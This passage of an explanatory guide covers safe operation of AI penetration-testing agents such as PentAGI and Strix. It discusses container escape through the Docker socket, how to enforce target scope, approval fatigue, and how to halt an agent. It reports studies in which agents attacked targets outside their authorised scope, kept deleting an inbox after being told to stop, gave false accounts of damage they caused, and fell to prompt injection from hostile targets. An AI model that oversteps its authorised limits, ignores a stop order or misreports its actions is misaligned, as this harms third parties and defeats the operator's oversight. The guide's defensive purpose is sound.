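Three of the steps must be done on both machines, which makes 34. Five firewall commands and three final checks bring the total to 42 actions, compared with four for the one-machine installer. Both servers must meet PentAGI's minimum processor and memory requirements, which doubles the hardware needed. Someone who has managed Linux servers could probably finish in an evening, but a beginner might well give up or copy the commands without noticing which ones matter.

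Even a careful operator would have some gaps in her setup. One step copies the certificates by logging in from the second machine to the first as root. If she leaves the key for that login on the second machine, an agent that takes over that machine could use it to log in to the first. The guide lists network isolation as a benefit, but its firewall rules cover only traffic coming in to the second machine, so they don't stop the agent from contacting the first machine or anything else on a home network. One rule also opens 2,001 ports to any sender so that systems under test can connect back, although the guide's comment describes it as a rule for target networks.

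An easier option is rootless mode, in which the container service runs under an ordinary account. The README suggests rootless Docker and gives four steps for configuring rootless Podman, an alternative to Docker. An agent that escaped the container would have that account's permissions, not root's. This gives little protection to a hobbyist who uses her everyday account, because that account owns the files she cares about. A new, empty account would be much better and takes a minute to create.

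### How Strix can be isolated from the host and still reach it

Strix's documentation, also undated and on Mintlify, seems to contradict itself. The sandbox page says the container's network is isolated from the host, but the Docker settings page says the container can reach services on the host through the name host.docker.internal.

The container has its own network interfaces, addresses and ports, but it is still connected to the host. If a tool in the container opens port 3000, port 3000 on the laptop stays free, and if the agent uses NET_ADMIN to rewrite its routes, the laptop's routes stay the same. Learn Docker's *Docker network and network namespaces in practice* explains that a container can use services on the host even when its Docker network is cut off from the internet.

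Strix needs this connection to reach Juice Shop when the student runs it on her laptop and gives Strix a target on "localhost". A computer uses that name for itself, so inside the container it would refer to the container. Strix therefore replaces "localhost" with the special name. Through the same connection, the agent may also find a test database without a password or the control page of some other program.

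How much the agent finds depends partly on the computer. Docker Desktop generally forwards these connections even to services that accept only local traffic. On Linux without Docker Desktop, the agent can normally reach only services that accept non-local traffic. Closing the route takes extra firewall rules, like those Palo Alto Networks publishes for its own containers. A student with a local target can't close it completely, but she can stop other services before a test, or run the target in a second container on the same Docker network and block access to the host.

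Strix's documentation is also inconsistent about files. The page on Docker settings says that Strix copies local source code into the container, but then refers to the same folders as mounted. The page on the sandbox says that only the /workspace folder is mounted from the host. An agent that ruins the code would ruin the original if the folder is mounted, but only the copy if Strix makes one. A developer who isn't sure can protect the original by giving Strix a spare copy.

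In Strix, the agent's tools run as a non-root user called "pentester", which can use sudo to run commands as root. The ordinary account therefore does little to restrict the agent, though the container's limits still apply to root inside it. According to one page, Strix sets no limits on memory or processor use by default, but according to the other, it manages them automatically. Without limits, a runaway scan could freeze the laptop.

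### The defaults compared

In the table, "not stated" means the documentation described above does not give the setting. "Unconfirmed" means the operator should treat the setting as unknown until she checks the installed copy.

| Framework, version and date | In a container by default? | User | Added network privileges | Folders and Docker socket | Access to host services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
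| PentAGI main service (README later than February 2026, version not stated) | Yes | Root | Not stated | Docker socket, plus storage for data and certificates | Controls the host's Docker |
| PentAGI workers (undated pages, version not stated) | Yes | Not stated | NET_RAW; NET_ADMIN listed as on, but disputed | Socket listed as on, but unconfirmed; other folders not stated | Not stated |
| Strix (sandbox image 0.1.12, undated pages) | Yes, for the agent's tools | "pentester", with sudo | NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN | Target's source code, copied or mounted; no socket mentioned | Yes, by design |
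| Shannon (current version) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, but needs the source code | Unconfirmed, but needs a route to the running application |
| PentestGPT (current version) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| CAI (current version) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Strix looks safer than PentAGI on the most important setting, since its documentation doesn't mention a Docker socket inside the container. However, both Strix pages advise Linux users who get permission errors to add themselves to the docker group, and neither includes VXControl's warning about root-equivalent power.

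How the other three frameworks work suggests what an operator should check first. Shannon reads an application's source code and attacks a running copy, so she should check whether it can also write to the code folder. PentestGPT relies on Claude Code or Codex, so she should find out where the login for that service is stored and whether the agent's commands can read it. CAI users can add outside tools, which may run in different places, so she should check where each one runs. For any framework, if Docker's list of running containers stays empty during a test, the agent is probably working directly on the host.

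### What a virtual machine or separate computer adds

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that becomes root there, or exploits a flaw in that kernel, still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the operator's files. That software usually exposes much less to attack than a shared kernel does. The operator can also save a snapshot before each test and restore it afterwards.

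A single virtual machine is probably the best compromise for a hobbyist who wants to use PentAGI. She can create the machine, share no folders with it, and follow the four-step installation inside. The Docker socket then controls the virtual machine's Docker, and the laptop's files stay outside. This setup avoids the certificates and second server of the two-machine design, but it doesn't separate the agent from PentAGI's main service. An agent that breaks out of its container could therefore still take her model-provider keys and the results of earlier tests.

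Ready-made sandboxes are easier to set up but may not suit hacking tools. Docker's sandboxes for AI agents use a very small virtual machine as their main barrier and allow only filtered web traffic out. That might be enough to test Juice Shop, but a port scanner would not work. gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It handles the container's kernel requests in place of the host's kernel, and capabilities added to the container don't apply on the host.

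Running the agent on a separate computer removes the remaining hardware and software it shares with the operator's computer. An old laptop with a freshly installed operating system and no personal accounts would do. A rented server also keeps the agent off the home network, but many cloud servers can query an internal address that may give out credentials for the operator's cloud account. Palo Alto Networks recommends firewall rules that block containers from reaching that address.

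A virtual machine or spare laptop does not protect anything the operator puts inside it. An agent running there can still use a cloud key that has permission to rent computers, so JertLinc's bill would have been the same. Both also normally remain on the home network, so an agent on a spare laptop can still reach the family's file server unless the operator puts the laptop on a guest network that blocks access to other devices.

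These barriers barely protect the target or bystanders, because the agent needs a network connection to do its job. A separate machine would clearly have prevented only one of the eight accidents in the earlier table, the deleted home directory. It would not have protected the company that shared a name with Opus 4.7's fictional target.

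## How the agent is kept to authorised targets

A container or a spare laptop limits the harm an agent can do to its operator. Protecting everyone else depends on which systems the agent can reach. An operator can list the authorised targets in the prompt, which contains the model's instructions, and rely on the model to follow them. She can also enforce the list with a firewall, which can block network connections, or a proxy, which relays requests and can refuse them. Both work even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

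### A scope written in the prompt

A written scope can be exact. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces the prompt for an agent that tested a university's computer science network. The prompt lists seven public and five private address ranges, nearly 8,000 addresses in total, with an instruction not to access any others. The model still has to apply that list correctly to every command.

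Models often go outside their authorised scope when it keeps them from reaching their goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the stated scope. In one, the agent had an ordinary help-desk account and needed a code from a restricted ticket. It could get the code by assigning the ticket to itself, which the scope forbade. Across 1,440 attempts, eight models went out of scope about 39% of the time. Opus 4.8 stayed within scope in 70% of its attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in only 34%, although Opus was the more capable hacker.

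These figures probably overstate the problem. Real tests usually offer a permitted way to make progress, and the language model that graded most of the attempts was too strict. A human expert who blindly checked 50 of the violations it reported agreed with 36. Writing the scope more formally doesn't seem to help much. When the researchers rewrote each casual scope as a formal bug-bounty brief, the overall violation rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points.

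Having a person at the keyboard is not enough to keep the agent in scope either. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 testers did the same eight-hour task on an isolated network. Half could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and 15 of those 20 went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without AI. The AI-assisted group made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the other group 8, but four people account for 87% of the 505, so the number of people who strayed is the better measure. The same model working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts in its single run.

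The transcripts show several ways that agents went beyond their authorised targets. One tester asked the agent to check two permitted subnets (sections of a network), and it found a third and tested that too. Another agent included an out-of-scope network in a list of possible next steps, and the tester picked it. The agent took the choice as permission and carried on even after recognising that the network was outside the original scope. In another run, the agent refused to leave the scope, but out-of-scope actions followed later. One professional surveyed for the study blamed long sessions, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation and can lose the limits on scope.

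The study covers one model and one network, so other set-ups may produce fewer violations. Yu and colleagues conclude that the system should enforce the scope, for example by checking each command's target and restricting network access. That seems right for hobbyists too, since they usually supervise less closely than these testers did.

### What Strix enforces

Strix's documentation describes setting the agent's scope through text that the model reads. Strix's *AI Pentest Agent*, a product page, tells users to "set a strict scope" and let the agent work. The Strix README suggests putting rules of engagement, scope and exclusions in an instruction file. The examples in Strix's *Custom Instructions* include an order not to test two parts of a website and a list of third-party integrations under the heading "Out of Scope".

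According to codedocs' *Authorized scope injected into system prompt at render time*, a third-party summary that marks its own source as unverified, Strix puts the authorised targets in the system prompt, the fixed instructions sent with every request to the model. This may make it harder for a web page to replace those targets by announcing new ones, but the model could still ignore the original targets.

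Strix also includes a proxy, Caido, with allowlists and denylists that seem meant to keep irrelevant requests out of the traffic log. According to the Strix manual, they "filter traffic to relevant domains", and the sample denylist contains image files and stylesheets. The agent's own scripts can change these rules, so they would be a poor barrier even if they blocked traffic. Port scanners also bypass a web proxy. The manual describes no other block on outgoing connections, so an operator should assume that Strix's rules of engagement are advice to the model and are not enforced.

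An operator can accidentally widen the scope by giving Strix a file that describes an application's programming interface, because Strix treats every server address in the file as authorised. Developers often list the live server beside the test server in such files, so it is worth deleting the live server's address before supplying the file.

To verify a domain on Strix's paid cloud service, the customer adds a record to the domain's public settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do. The free program does not appear to have this check.

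### What other projects check

In RedAmon 2.3.0, an operator can import the client's rules, and the software applies their excluded hosts, rate limits and time windows during reconnaissance. For the agent that then takes over, the README lists the controls as text in the prompt, a cap on how far the attack may progress, and limits on which tools it can use. It does not list excluded hosts among these controls, so once exploitation begins, protecting a host that the scanner skipped may depend on the model following its prompt.

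RedAmon also has a guardrail against unauthorised targets such as government sites, banks, large technology companies and social media platforms. The guardrail is a language model that runs when the operator creates a project and when the agent starts. It would probably stop a student who entered a bank's address, but it would be less likely to stop one who entered the address of a dentist's website.

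Zen-AI-Pentest blocks private network addresses, the operator's own computer and local domain names by default. This protects a family file server, but the package page doesn't mention a list of authorised targets, so the tool seems to accept any public address. The default would stop a beginner from practising on a copy of Juice Shop on her laptop but let her attack a stranger's online shop, which is almost the reverse of what she needs. The page's example scan targets a private range that the default should block, so she should test the setting before relying on it.

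AEGIS, another hacking agent, comes closer to a real permission check. Its scope file lists permitted and excluded target names, who authorised the test, and when the permission expires. The program compares every tool run and web request with the file, and stops making requests after the expiry date. It can't verify that the person named in the file really agreed.

A stricter arrangement enforces the limits outside the agent's container. The operator places the container on a private Docker network and runs a proxy with an allowlist of domains. Firewall rules on the host block every other route to the internet. A practice target can sit on the same private network, where the agent reaches it directly. Even as root in its container, the agent can't edit the allowlist or the firewall unless it has access to the Docker socket, which would also let it start a new container outside the restricted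 network.

### One request, from command to connection

Suppose a consultant has permission to test shop.example.com, and the model outputs a command to run a tool that fetches the site's front page. The framework reads the command and starts the tool. The tool looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), connects to the numerical address that DNS returns, and requests the page. A check can run at any of these steps.

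| Where the check sits | What it can compare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, before the tool starts | The target named in the command | Targets inside a script, and links the tool follows by itself |
| DNS lookup | The name | Commands that use a numerical address |
| Firewall, at connection | The address and port | Which of several websites at that address the tool wants |
| Proxy | The name, and the page if the proxy can decrypt traffic | Traffic that does not use the proxy |

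If the shop redirects visitors to a login page on another company's domain, the tool looks up that domain and connects to the new server. A check on the original command has already finished by then, but a proxy or firewall can still block the connection. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes redirects and name lookups as a common way agents reach out-of-scope hosts.

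A proxy and a firewall work best together because the proxy filters web traffic by hostname and the firewall stops tools from bypassing the proxy. If a flaw lets the agent make the target contact another system, however, that traffic starts at the target and doesn't pass through the operator's filters. Filtering by address also does little to prevent forbidden actions on a permitted host, such as reassigning the help-desk ticket. ScopeBench classifies only two of its 30 tasks as moving from one host to another, so a firewall would probably have missed many of the violations.

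### Shared, borrowed and reassigned addresses

On cheap web hosting, hundreds of unrelated sites can share one IP address, so a firewall that allows the address allows all of them. A proxy can tell the sites apart by name, but a port scan or a flood of requests still affects the whole machine.

Content-delivery networks (CDNs) cause a similar problem. They keep copies of a website on servers around the world, so looking up the site's name returns an address that belongs to the CDN and serves many other customers. Scanning that address tests the CDN, which has not agreed to it. Many pages also load scripts and fonts from a CDN, and stop working if a filter blocks it. In *AI Pentesting Scope*, the security company Escape describes a proxy that blocks out-of-scope requests during its AI tests. Even in strict mode, the proxy permits read-only requests to common CDNs so that pages can display.

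Third-party login and payment services are harder to block, because the agent may have to send them data to complete a purchase. The operator can often avoid the login provider by signing in herself and giving the agent the resulting session. Many payment providers offer a test mode with fake cards, though their rules still apply. If neither option is available, testing that part of the site manually is safer than giving the agent access to the provider's whole domain.

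When a company gives up a rented server, the cloud provider takes back its IP address and may assign it to another customer within hours. An agent working from last month's address list can therefore attack a stranger's server. The company's DNS records may also be out of date, so that a valid name points to somebody else's machine. Looking up every name again just before the test catches some of these changes.

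Filters don't correct a mistyped target address. If the operator swaps two digits and copies the result into the allowlist, the firewall will allow the wrong system and block the right one. To confirm the target, she needs evidence from it, such as a file that the owner places on the server or a DNS record like the one Strix's cloud service requires. This would also help with the kind of mistake Anthropic found in its review of test runs, where a real company had the same name as the fictional target.

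### A company with 40 subdomains

Suppose a company hires a small consultancy to test its domain, which has 40 subdomains. The company runs 34 of them, and outside suppliers run the other six on their own servers, including the careers page, the help desk and the newsletter. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, which govern the software company's internal attack team, treat third-party systems that GitLab uses as in scope but note that testing them often requires their owners' permission.

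Of the company's own 34 subdomains, 28 are on servers with permanent addresses, four are behind a CDN, and two are on rented cloud servers. One supplier's subdomain uses the same CDN addresses. A technician recorded the addresses of all 34 a month ago, and the two cloud servers have since changed addresses.

| Scope list | Company's subdomains the agent can reach | Suppliers' subdomains the agent can reach | Strangers' systems at risk |
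|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard for the whole domain, enforced by name | 34 of 34 | 6 of 6 | Only where a DNS record is out of date |
| Fixed address list, enforced by a firewall | 32 of 34 | 1 of 6 | Other customers of the CDN, and whoever now has the two old cloud addresses |
| List of names that the owner has confirmed | 34 of 34 | 0 of 6 | Only where a DNS record is out of date |

The wildcard is the easiest to write and blocks nothing it should allow, but it exposes all six suppliers to the agent. Checking for a DNS record that proves control of the domain wouldn't reveal the problem, because the company does control it. The address list wrongly blocks two of the company's own systems and lets the agent reach strangers' systems.

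The owner-confirmed list is correct on the first day. If the company adds two subdomains during the test, the list wrongly blocks both until someone confirms them. The wildcard allows them at once, but it also allows any that a new supplier runs. The confirmed list is still the best choice for a small team, because adding a missing subdomain takes an email and perhaps an hour, whereas the consultancy could lose its client if the agent attacks a supplier.

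The consultancy needs a second list for port scans and other traffic that a web proxy can't filter by domain name. This list could safely contain the addresses of the servers behind the 28 subdomains if the company controls those servers and nobody else uses them.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* proposes a small model that estimates whether each newly discovered subdomain is in scope and passes unclear cases to a person. In its example, a score of 0.55 would prompt a human decision. Unlike a chatbot, the model always gives the same answer for the same input, but that answer can still be wrong because, for example, the name of a careers page doesn't show who runs its server.

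### Why the agent needs some internet access

Blocking everything except the target would be simplest. This works for a practice target on the operator's laptop if the model runs there too. Most other tests also need access to the model's provider and a source of tools and updates. Because some flaws produce no visible response, many also need call-back tests, which check whether the target contacts a server the testers control. Strix includes Interactsh for this.

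It is better to give each part of the framework only the network access it needs than to open the whole internet, which would let the agent reach unauthorised targets. The part that calls the model can be limited to the model provider, and the container that runs the tools can be limited to the authorised targets. Aikido separates planning from execution in this way, and keeps its passwords and internal systems out of the execution environment. PentAGI runs its main service and its workers in separate containers, so an operator could probably apply different firewall rules to each.

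Operators can install updates before the test starts, while the agent is switched off. If the agent has to install something later, it can use a local mirror, a copy of a software registry that allows downloads but not uploads. Allowing access to a mirror and blocking the rest of the internet would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package on PyPI. It would also have let the AI Security Institute's agents download tools, which was why the institute opened their internet access.

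For call-back tests, the operator can rent a small server that only records incoming connections. The agent can then read that record without having permission to contact arbitrary servers. In the university test, the agent's prompt included an instruction to host its own call-back tools. Self-hosting also keeps details of flaws in a client's systems away from public services.

Setting up a proxy and firewall takes more work than adding a sentence to an instruction file, but someone who already uses Docker could probably do it in an afternoon, then reuse the setup with a new allowlist for each target.

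### What the law says

Caldwell and colleagues warn that a bug-bounty agent may break the law when it goes outside the programme's scope, even if the flaw it finds is genuine. Whether this is a crime depends largely on what the operator knew and intended.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. The intent need not concern any particular computer, but the person must know that the access is unauthorised. An operator who mistypes a target would therefore probably not commit this offence, because she believed she had permission. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. The person must still know that the act is unauthorised, but recklessness about the damage is enough. Parliament passed the Act without a specific defence for good-faith research.

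The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also covers damage, including damage caused recklessly after intentional unauthorised access. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must be designed to avoid harm, and must produce information that serves mainly to improve security.

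The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent the target's owner from suing. An operator who left an agent with an open internet connection running overnight against a live system may also find it hard to argue that the test was designed to avoid harm.

Both laws concern a person's state of mind, and neither has a rule for a model that leaves the scope by itself. Records would help an operator show what she meant to do. The Strix guidance on responsible use suggests writing down the target, who authorised the test and when the permission ends. The allowlist and the agent's logs would also be useful evidence, but they can count against her. If the logs show that she saw the agent attacking a supplier's server and let it continue, she can no longer say it was a mistake.

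## How approval steps and limits restrain harmful actions

An agent that stays within its authorised target can still take the target offline or delete its data. Keygraph therefore warns against running Shannon on production systems, where it could change or delete real data or run commands on the target. Keygraph intends Shannon only for local copies, staging sites (rehearsal versions of a live site) and other test environments "where data integrity is not a concern".

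### Why proving a flaw is riskier than looking for one

A passive check gathers evidence without attacking. It might compare a web server's version number with a list of known flaws, or search public archives for a site's old pages without contacting the site. A mistake usually results in a false alarm, for example when the owner has fixed the flaw but the version number hasn't changed.

Keygraph says Shannon "is not a passive scanner". Its "no exploit, no report" rule spares developers many false alarms, but it means the agent has to cause some of the harm before it can report a flaw. Suppose it suspects from the source code that any customer of a web shop can cancel another customer's order. To prove this, it has to cancel an order. On a test copy the order is made up, but on the live site a customer's parcel may never arrive. A careful tester would avoid this by opening two accounts and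 using one to cancel the other's order, but the model may not think to do so.

An agent can often prove that a database is exposed by reading a single unimportant record. But flaws that let an intruder delete data or overload a server are harder to prove without doing some damage.

### Approval before an action

An approval step makes the framework pause until a person allows or refuses an action. RedAmon can pause before running high-impact tools, including port scanners, password guessers and the general command line, and the operator can edit the command before allowing it. CodeWall, a commercial hacking agent, can pause before a whole phase of the test, but these pauses are off by default. An operator could let it map a site unattended and require approval before exploitation begins.

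PentAGI's ASK_USER option, also off by default, lets the agent consult the user during a task. Even when it is on, the model probably decides when to ask, so the option is weaker than an approval step that the framework enforces. PentestGPT's default mode has no human in the loop, and Shannon runs a whole test from one command.

If the operator is asleep, an approval step pauses the run until morning. That is safe, but it gives her a reason to turn the step off. The step also fails if the approval prompt doesn't make clear what the command will do, or if she has stopped reading the prompts.

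### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The evidence comes from users of coding agents, whose approval prompts look much like those of hacking agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

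The testers had no files of their own at stake, so people protecting real data may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated check to replace the prompts. Even so, the testers' catch rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on it. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of prompts in normal use, but this is weaker evidence because most of those commands are presumably harmless.

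Surveys also suggest that many people approve permission prompts without reading them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Such answers probably overstate how careful people are. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

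In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points to the 11% that got past the check. The check might also do worse with a hacking agent, because Anthropic built it to block actions that are destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and much of a penetration test consists of such actions.

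### Every command, or only the irreversible ones

Asking about every command ensures that a person sees each action before it goes ahead, but that person may still approve dangerous ones. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20. In a run of 100 commands, half would come after that point. The operator would also spend 25 minutes answering prompts, at 15 seconds each.

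If three of the 100 commands were irreversible and the framework asked only about those, she would do better. But early in their sessions, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so the remaining prompts also have to be easy to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reader little information. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. A good prompt might show that the next step will delete 4,000 customer records and that the latest backup is a week old.

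People who get fewer approval prompts don't automatically judge them better. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some decided on each action individually, while others first set standing rules for categories such as deleting things and spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than without. Those who set rules had mostly chosen "ask", then approved the actions when asked. Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anybody, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs.

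The framework also has to identify which actions are irreversible. In the simulated sessions of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 under a policy that required approval only for payment amounts and new payees. Actions that never required approval accounted for 0.25 of that. The results depend on an assumption about how quickly people tire, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

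A hacking agent's harmful actions are especially hard to separate from its harmless ones. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that filters on the text of a command are unreliable, because many different commands can delete the same file. When the target is a website, the same program can send a request to view an order or a request to cancel it. Whether the cancellation is permanent depends on the shop's software, which the agent's framework has no access to.

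On balance, approving only irreversible actions is the better choice for a small operator, provided she doesn't rely on the framework to identify all of them. She can also approve the overall plan before exploitation starts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections will have nothing to do with safety. She can also give the agent a test account that can't delete anything, so an action the framework misjudges is more likely to fail.

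Larger organisations use similar schemes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for the rest. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

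### Caps on tool calls

A cap on tool calls takes effect after an agent has made a set number of calls. It is good at stopping an agent that repeats itself overnight and runs up a bill. PentAGI's README lists a default limit of 100 calls for general agents, such as those that attack the target and write code, and 20 for more limited agents, such as the planner and the report writer. These limits are always on.

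The caps apply to each agent, not to the whole job. PentAGI's README lists five general agent types and eight limited ones, so if one agent of each type reached its limit, the job would make 660 calls. PentAGI also has a monitor, off by default, that brings in an adviser after five identical calls or ten calls in total. The adviser judges whether the agent is making progress, so it would have no reason to interrupt an agent that was making progress on a harmful task, such as deleting a database.

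The cap treats every call as equal, although their effects can be very different:

| What the agent does | Tool calls | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 100 pages of a small website, one at a time | 100 | Almost none |
| Scans for five minutes at 10,000 packets a second | 1 | 3 million packets, perhaps an outage |
| Writes and runs a script that changes every customer's password | 2 | All customers locked out |
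| Deletes a database | 1 | Everything since the last backup |

Halving PentAGI's cap to 50 would stop the harmless browsing in the first row halfway and allow everything below it.

### Time limits

A time limit ends a command that has run too long, such as a scan that has hung or a password-guessing tool working through an enormous list. PentAGI allows a command to run for up to 20 minutes. If the agent sets a longer limit, PentAGI cuts it to five minutes.

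One agent could still run for about 33 hours if it issued a hundred successive commands of 20 minutes each, not counting the model's response time. Most of the incidents that Anthropic found in its own test runs could have fitted within that time. Few real commands take the full 20 minutes, but an operator who wants the agent to finish by a certain time needs a limit on the whole run. RedAmon gives each team of parallel agents a wall-clock timeout and each member of the team a maximum number of steps.

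No practical time limit would have prevented PocketOS's data loss, which took nine seconds. A time limit can also leave a change half finished by stopping a command early. If an agent creates an administrator account to prove a flaw and runs out of time before removing it, the account stays on the target, where somebody else could find it.

### Limits on traffic

Traffic limits protect a target from too many packets or requests at once. One example in PentAGI's documentation scans 256 addresses at 10,000 packets a second. If the packets were spread evenly, each address would receive about 39 a second, which most machines can handle. If an agent used the same setting on one small server, that server would receive all 10,000 a second, and it or the router in front of it might stop responding.

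PentAGI's documentation advises users to choose a scan intensity that avoids overloading the target. In practice, the model often sets the intensity because it writes the command. RedAmon can apply a client's rate limit during reconnaissance, and CodeWall paces its requests. Shannon's setting for parallel work lets the operator run fewer than the default five lines of attack at once to avoid being cut off by the model provider. This probably lightens the load on the target too, but it doesn't cap the number of requests.

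A rate limit set within each tool or agent does not cap their combined traffic. Five agents limited to 50 requests a second each can send 250 a second in total. The operator can enforce a total limit at the proxy or firewall that restricts which targets the agents can reach.

Slow traffic can also do damage. Many sites lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an agent that tries one password a minute could lock out real customers without coming near any traffic limit. A single request for an enormous report might slow a database for everyone. The rules for the test therefore need to forbid such actions separately.

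### Logs

Logs help the operator repair damage the agent has done, though they don't prevent it by themselves. If the agent created accounts, for example, the operator can find their names in the log and remove them. PentAGI automatically stores every command and its output. Shannon saves a readable record of the run, separate logs for each agent and copies of the prompts.

The agent's own summary is an unreliable way to learn about harm. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

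Logs can also have gaps. If an agent runs a script that sends 500 requests, the framework may record only the command and the script's output. A proxy that records web traffic would show each request. Logs may contain passwords and customers' data, so they need as much protection as the findings. In PentAGI, deleting a test session also permanently deletes its logs, so an operator who cleans up right after an accident could destroy the record of what happened.

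### Whether stopping the agent stops its commands

Stopping the model from choosing new commands doesn't necessarily end the ones already running. In PentAGI, an agent can start a command in the background and move on half a second later while the command continues. PentAGI's documentation for test sessions says that the stop control ends a session "gracefully", but not whether background commands end too. Removing the worker container after a test would end any command still running inside it, but an operator who presses stop because a server is failing can't assume that the container will be removed immediately.

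The time limit may not help either. The documentation's example of a background scan sets a one-hour timeout, three times the stated maximum. If the limit covers background commands, that scan would have five minutes to run. If it doesn't, the scan could run until it finishes or the container disappears.

Other software has the same problem. In E2B, a service that provides sandboxes for agents, a background command keeps running after the program that started it disconnects, until it finishes or its time limit expires. RedAmon has a separate control for cancelling background jobs. Shannon has a stop command and runs each scan in a temporary container. It can resume an interrupted run by skipping the agents that had finished. An agent interrupted during its attacks presumably starts again and might repeat changes it had already made.

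Sending the agent a message is the least reliable way to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

The surest way to halt the agent is to stop its worker container through Docker, which ends every process inside it. If the agent has access to the Docker socket, the operator should also look for other containers it has started. Disconnecting the laptop from the network immediately cuts the agent off from the target, but local commands keep running. Neither method ends a program the agent has already started on the target, so the target's owner needs to be reachable during the test.

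An operator can use a practice target to check whether pressing stop also ends commands the agent has already started. She asks the agent to start a harmless ten-minute command in the background, presses stop, and looks at the container's running processes. If the command is still running, she knows to stop the container in a real emergency.

### Backups and disposable copies

A disposable copy of the target protects against more of these accidents than any limit on the agent, because it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command. The student who breaks Juice Shop can delete it and start a new copy in a minute. A developer can do the same with her own application if the copy has fake customer data, its own database and passwords that don't work on the live service. She should also disconnect email and payments, or a test order could send real messages or charge a real card.

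Bug-bounty hunters usually can't copy the target, and a consultancy's client may not have a spare copy to test. In those cases, passive checks and a restricted test account are safer than proving a flaw by exploiting it, as Shannon does. If the client still wants exploitation, the client should take a backup just before the test and, unlike PocketOS, keep it where the agent's credentials don't work.

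The age of the backup determines how much data the client can lose. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the client loses 14 hours of orders even after restoring it. The client should also have practised a restore, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Many people harmed by coding agents had no usable backup. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. The researchers built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. YoloFS would protect files on the operator's computer, but not a remote website's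 database. If the target runs in a virtual machine, taking a snapshot before the test offers similar protection.

Restoring a snapshot or backup cannot recall an email or make a stolen record private again. If the agent has copied customers' data into its logs, restoring the database does not remove those copies, and the operator still has to delete them and tell the client.

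## How a hostile target can turn the agent against its operator

A hostile target can harm an agent's operator through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model reads and follows as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in a message to the model, from indirect injection, which is placed in material such as a web page or a tool's output. Hacking agents mostly face indirect injection because they spend their time reading content from systems they don't control.

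A target can be hostile even if its owner is honest. Customers write reviews on a web shop, and a server's logs record much of what visitors type, so a stranger could plant text there for the agent to read. An intruder who broke into the system before the test could do the same.

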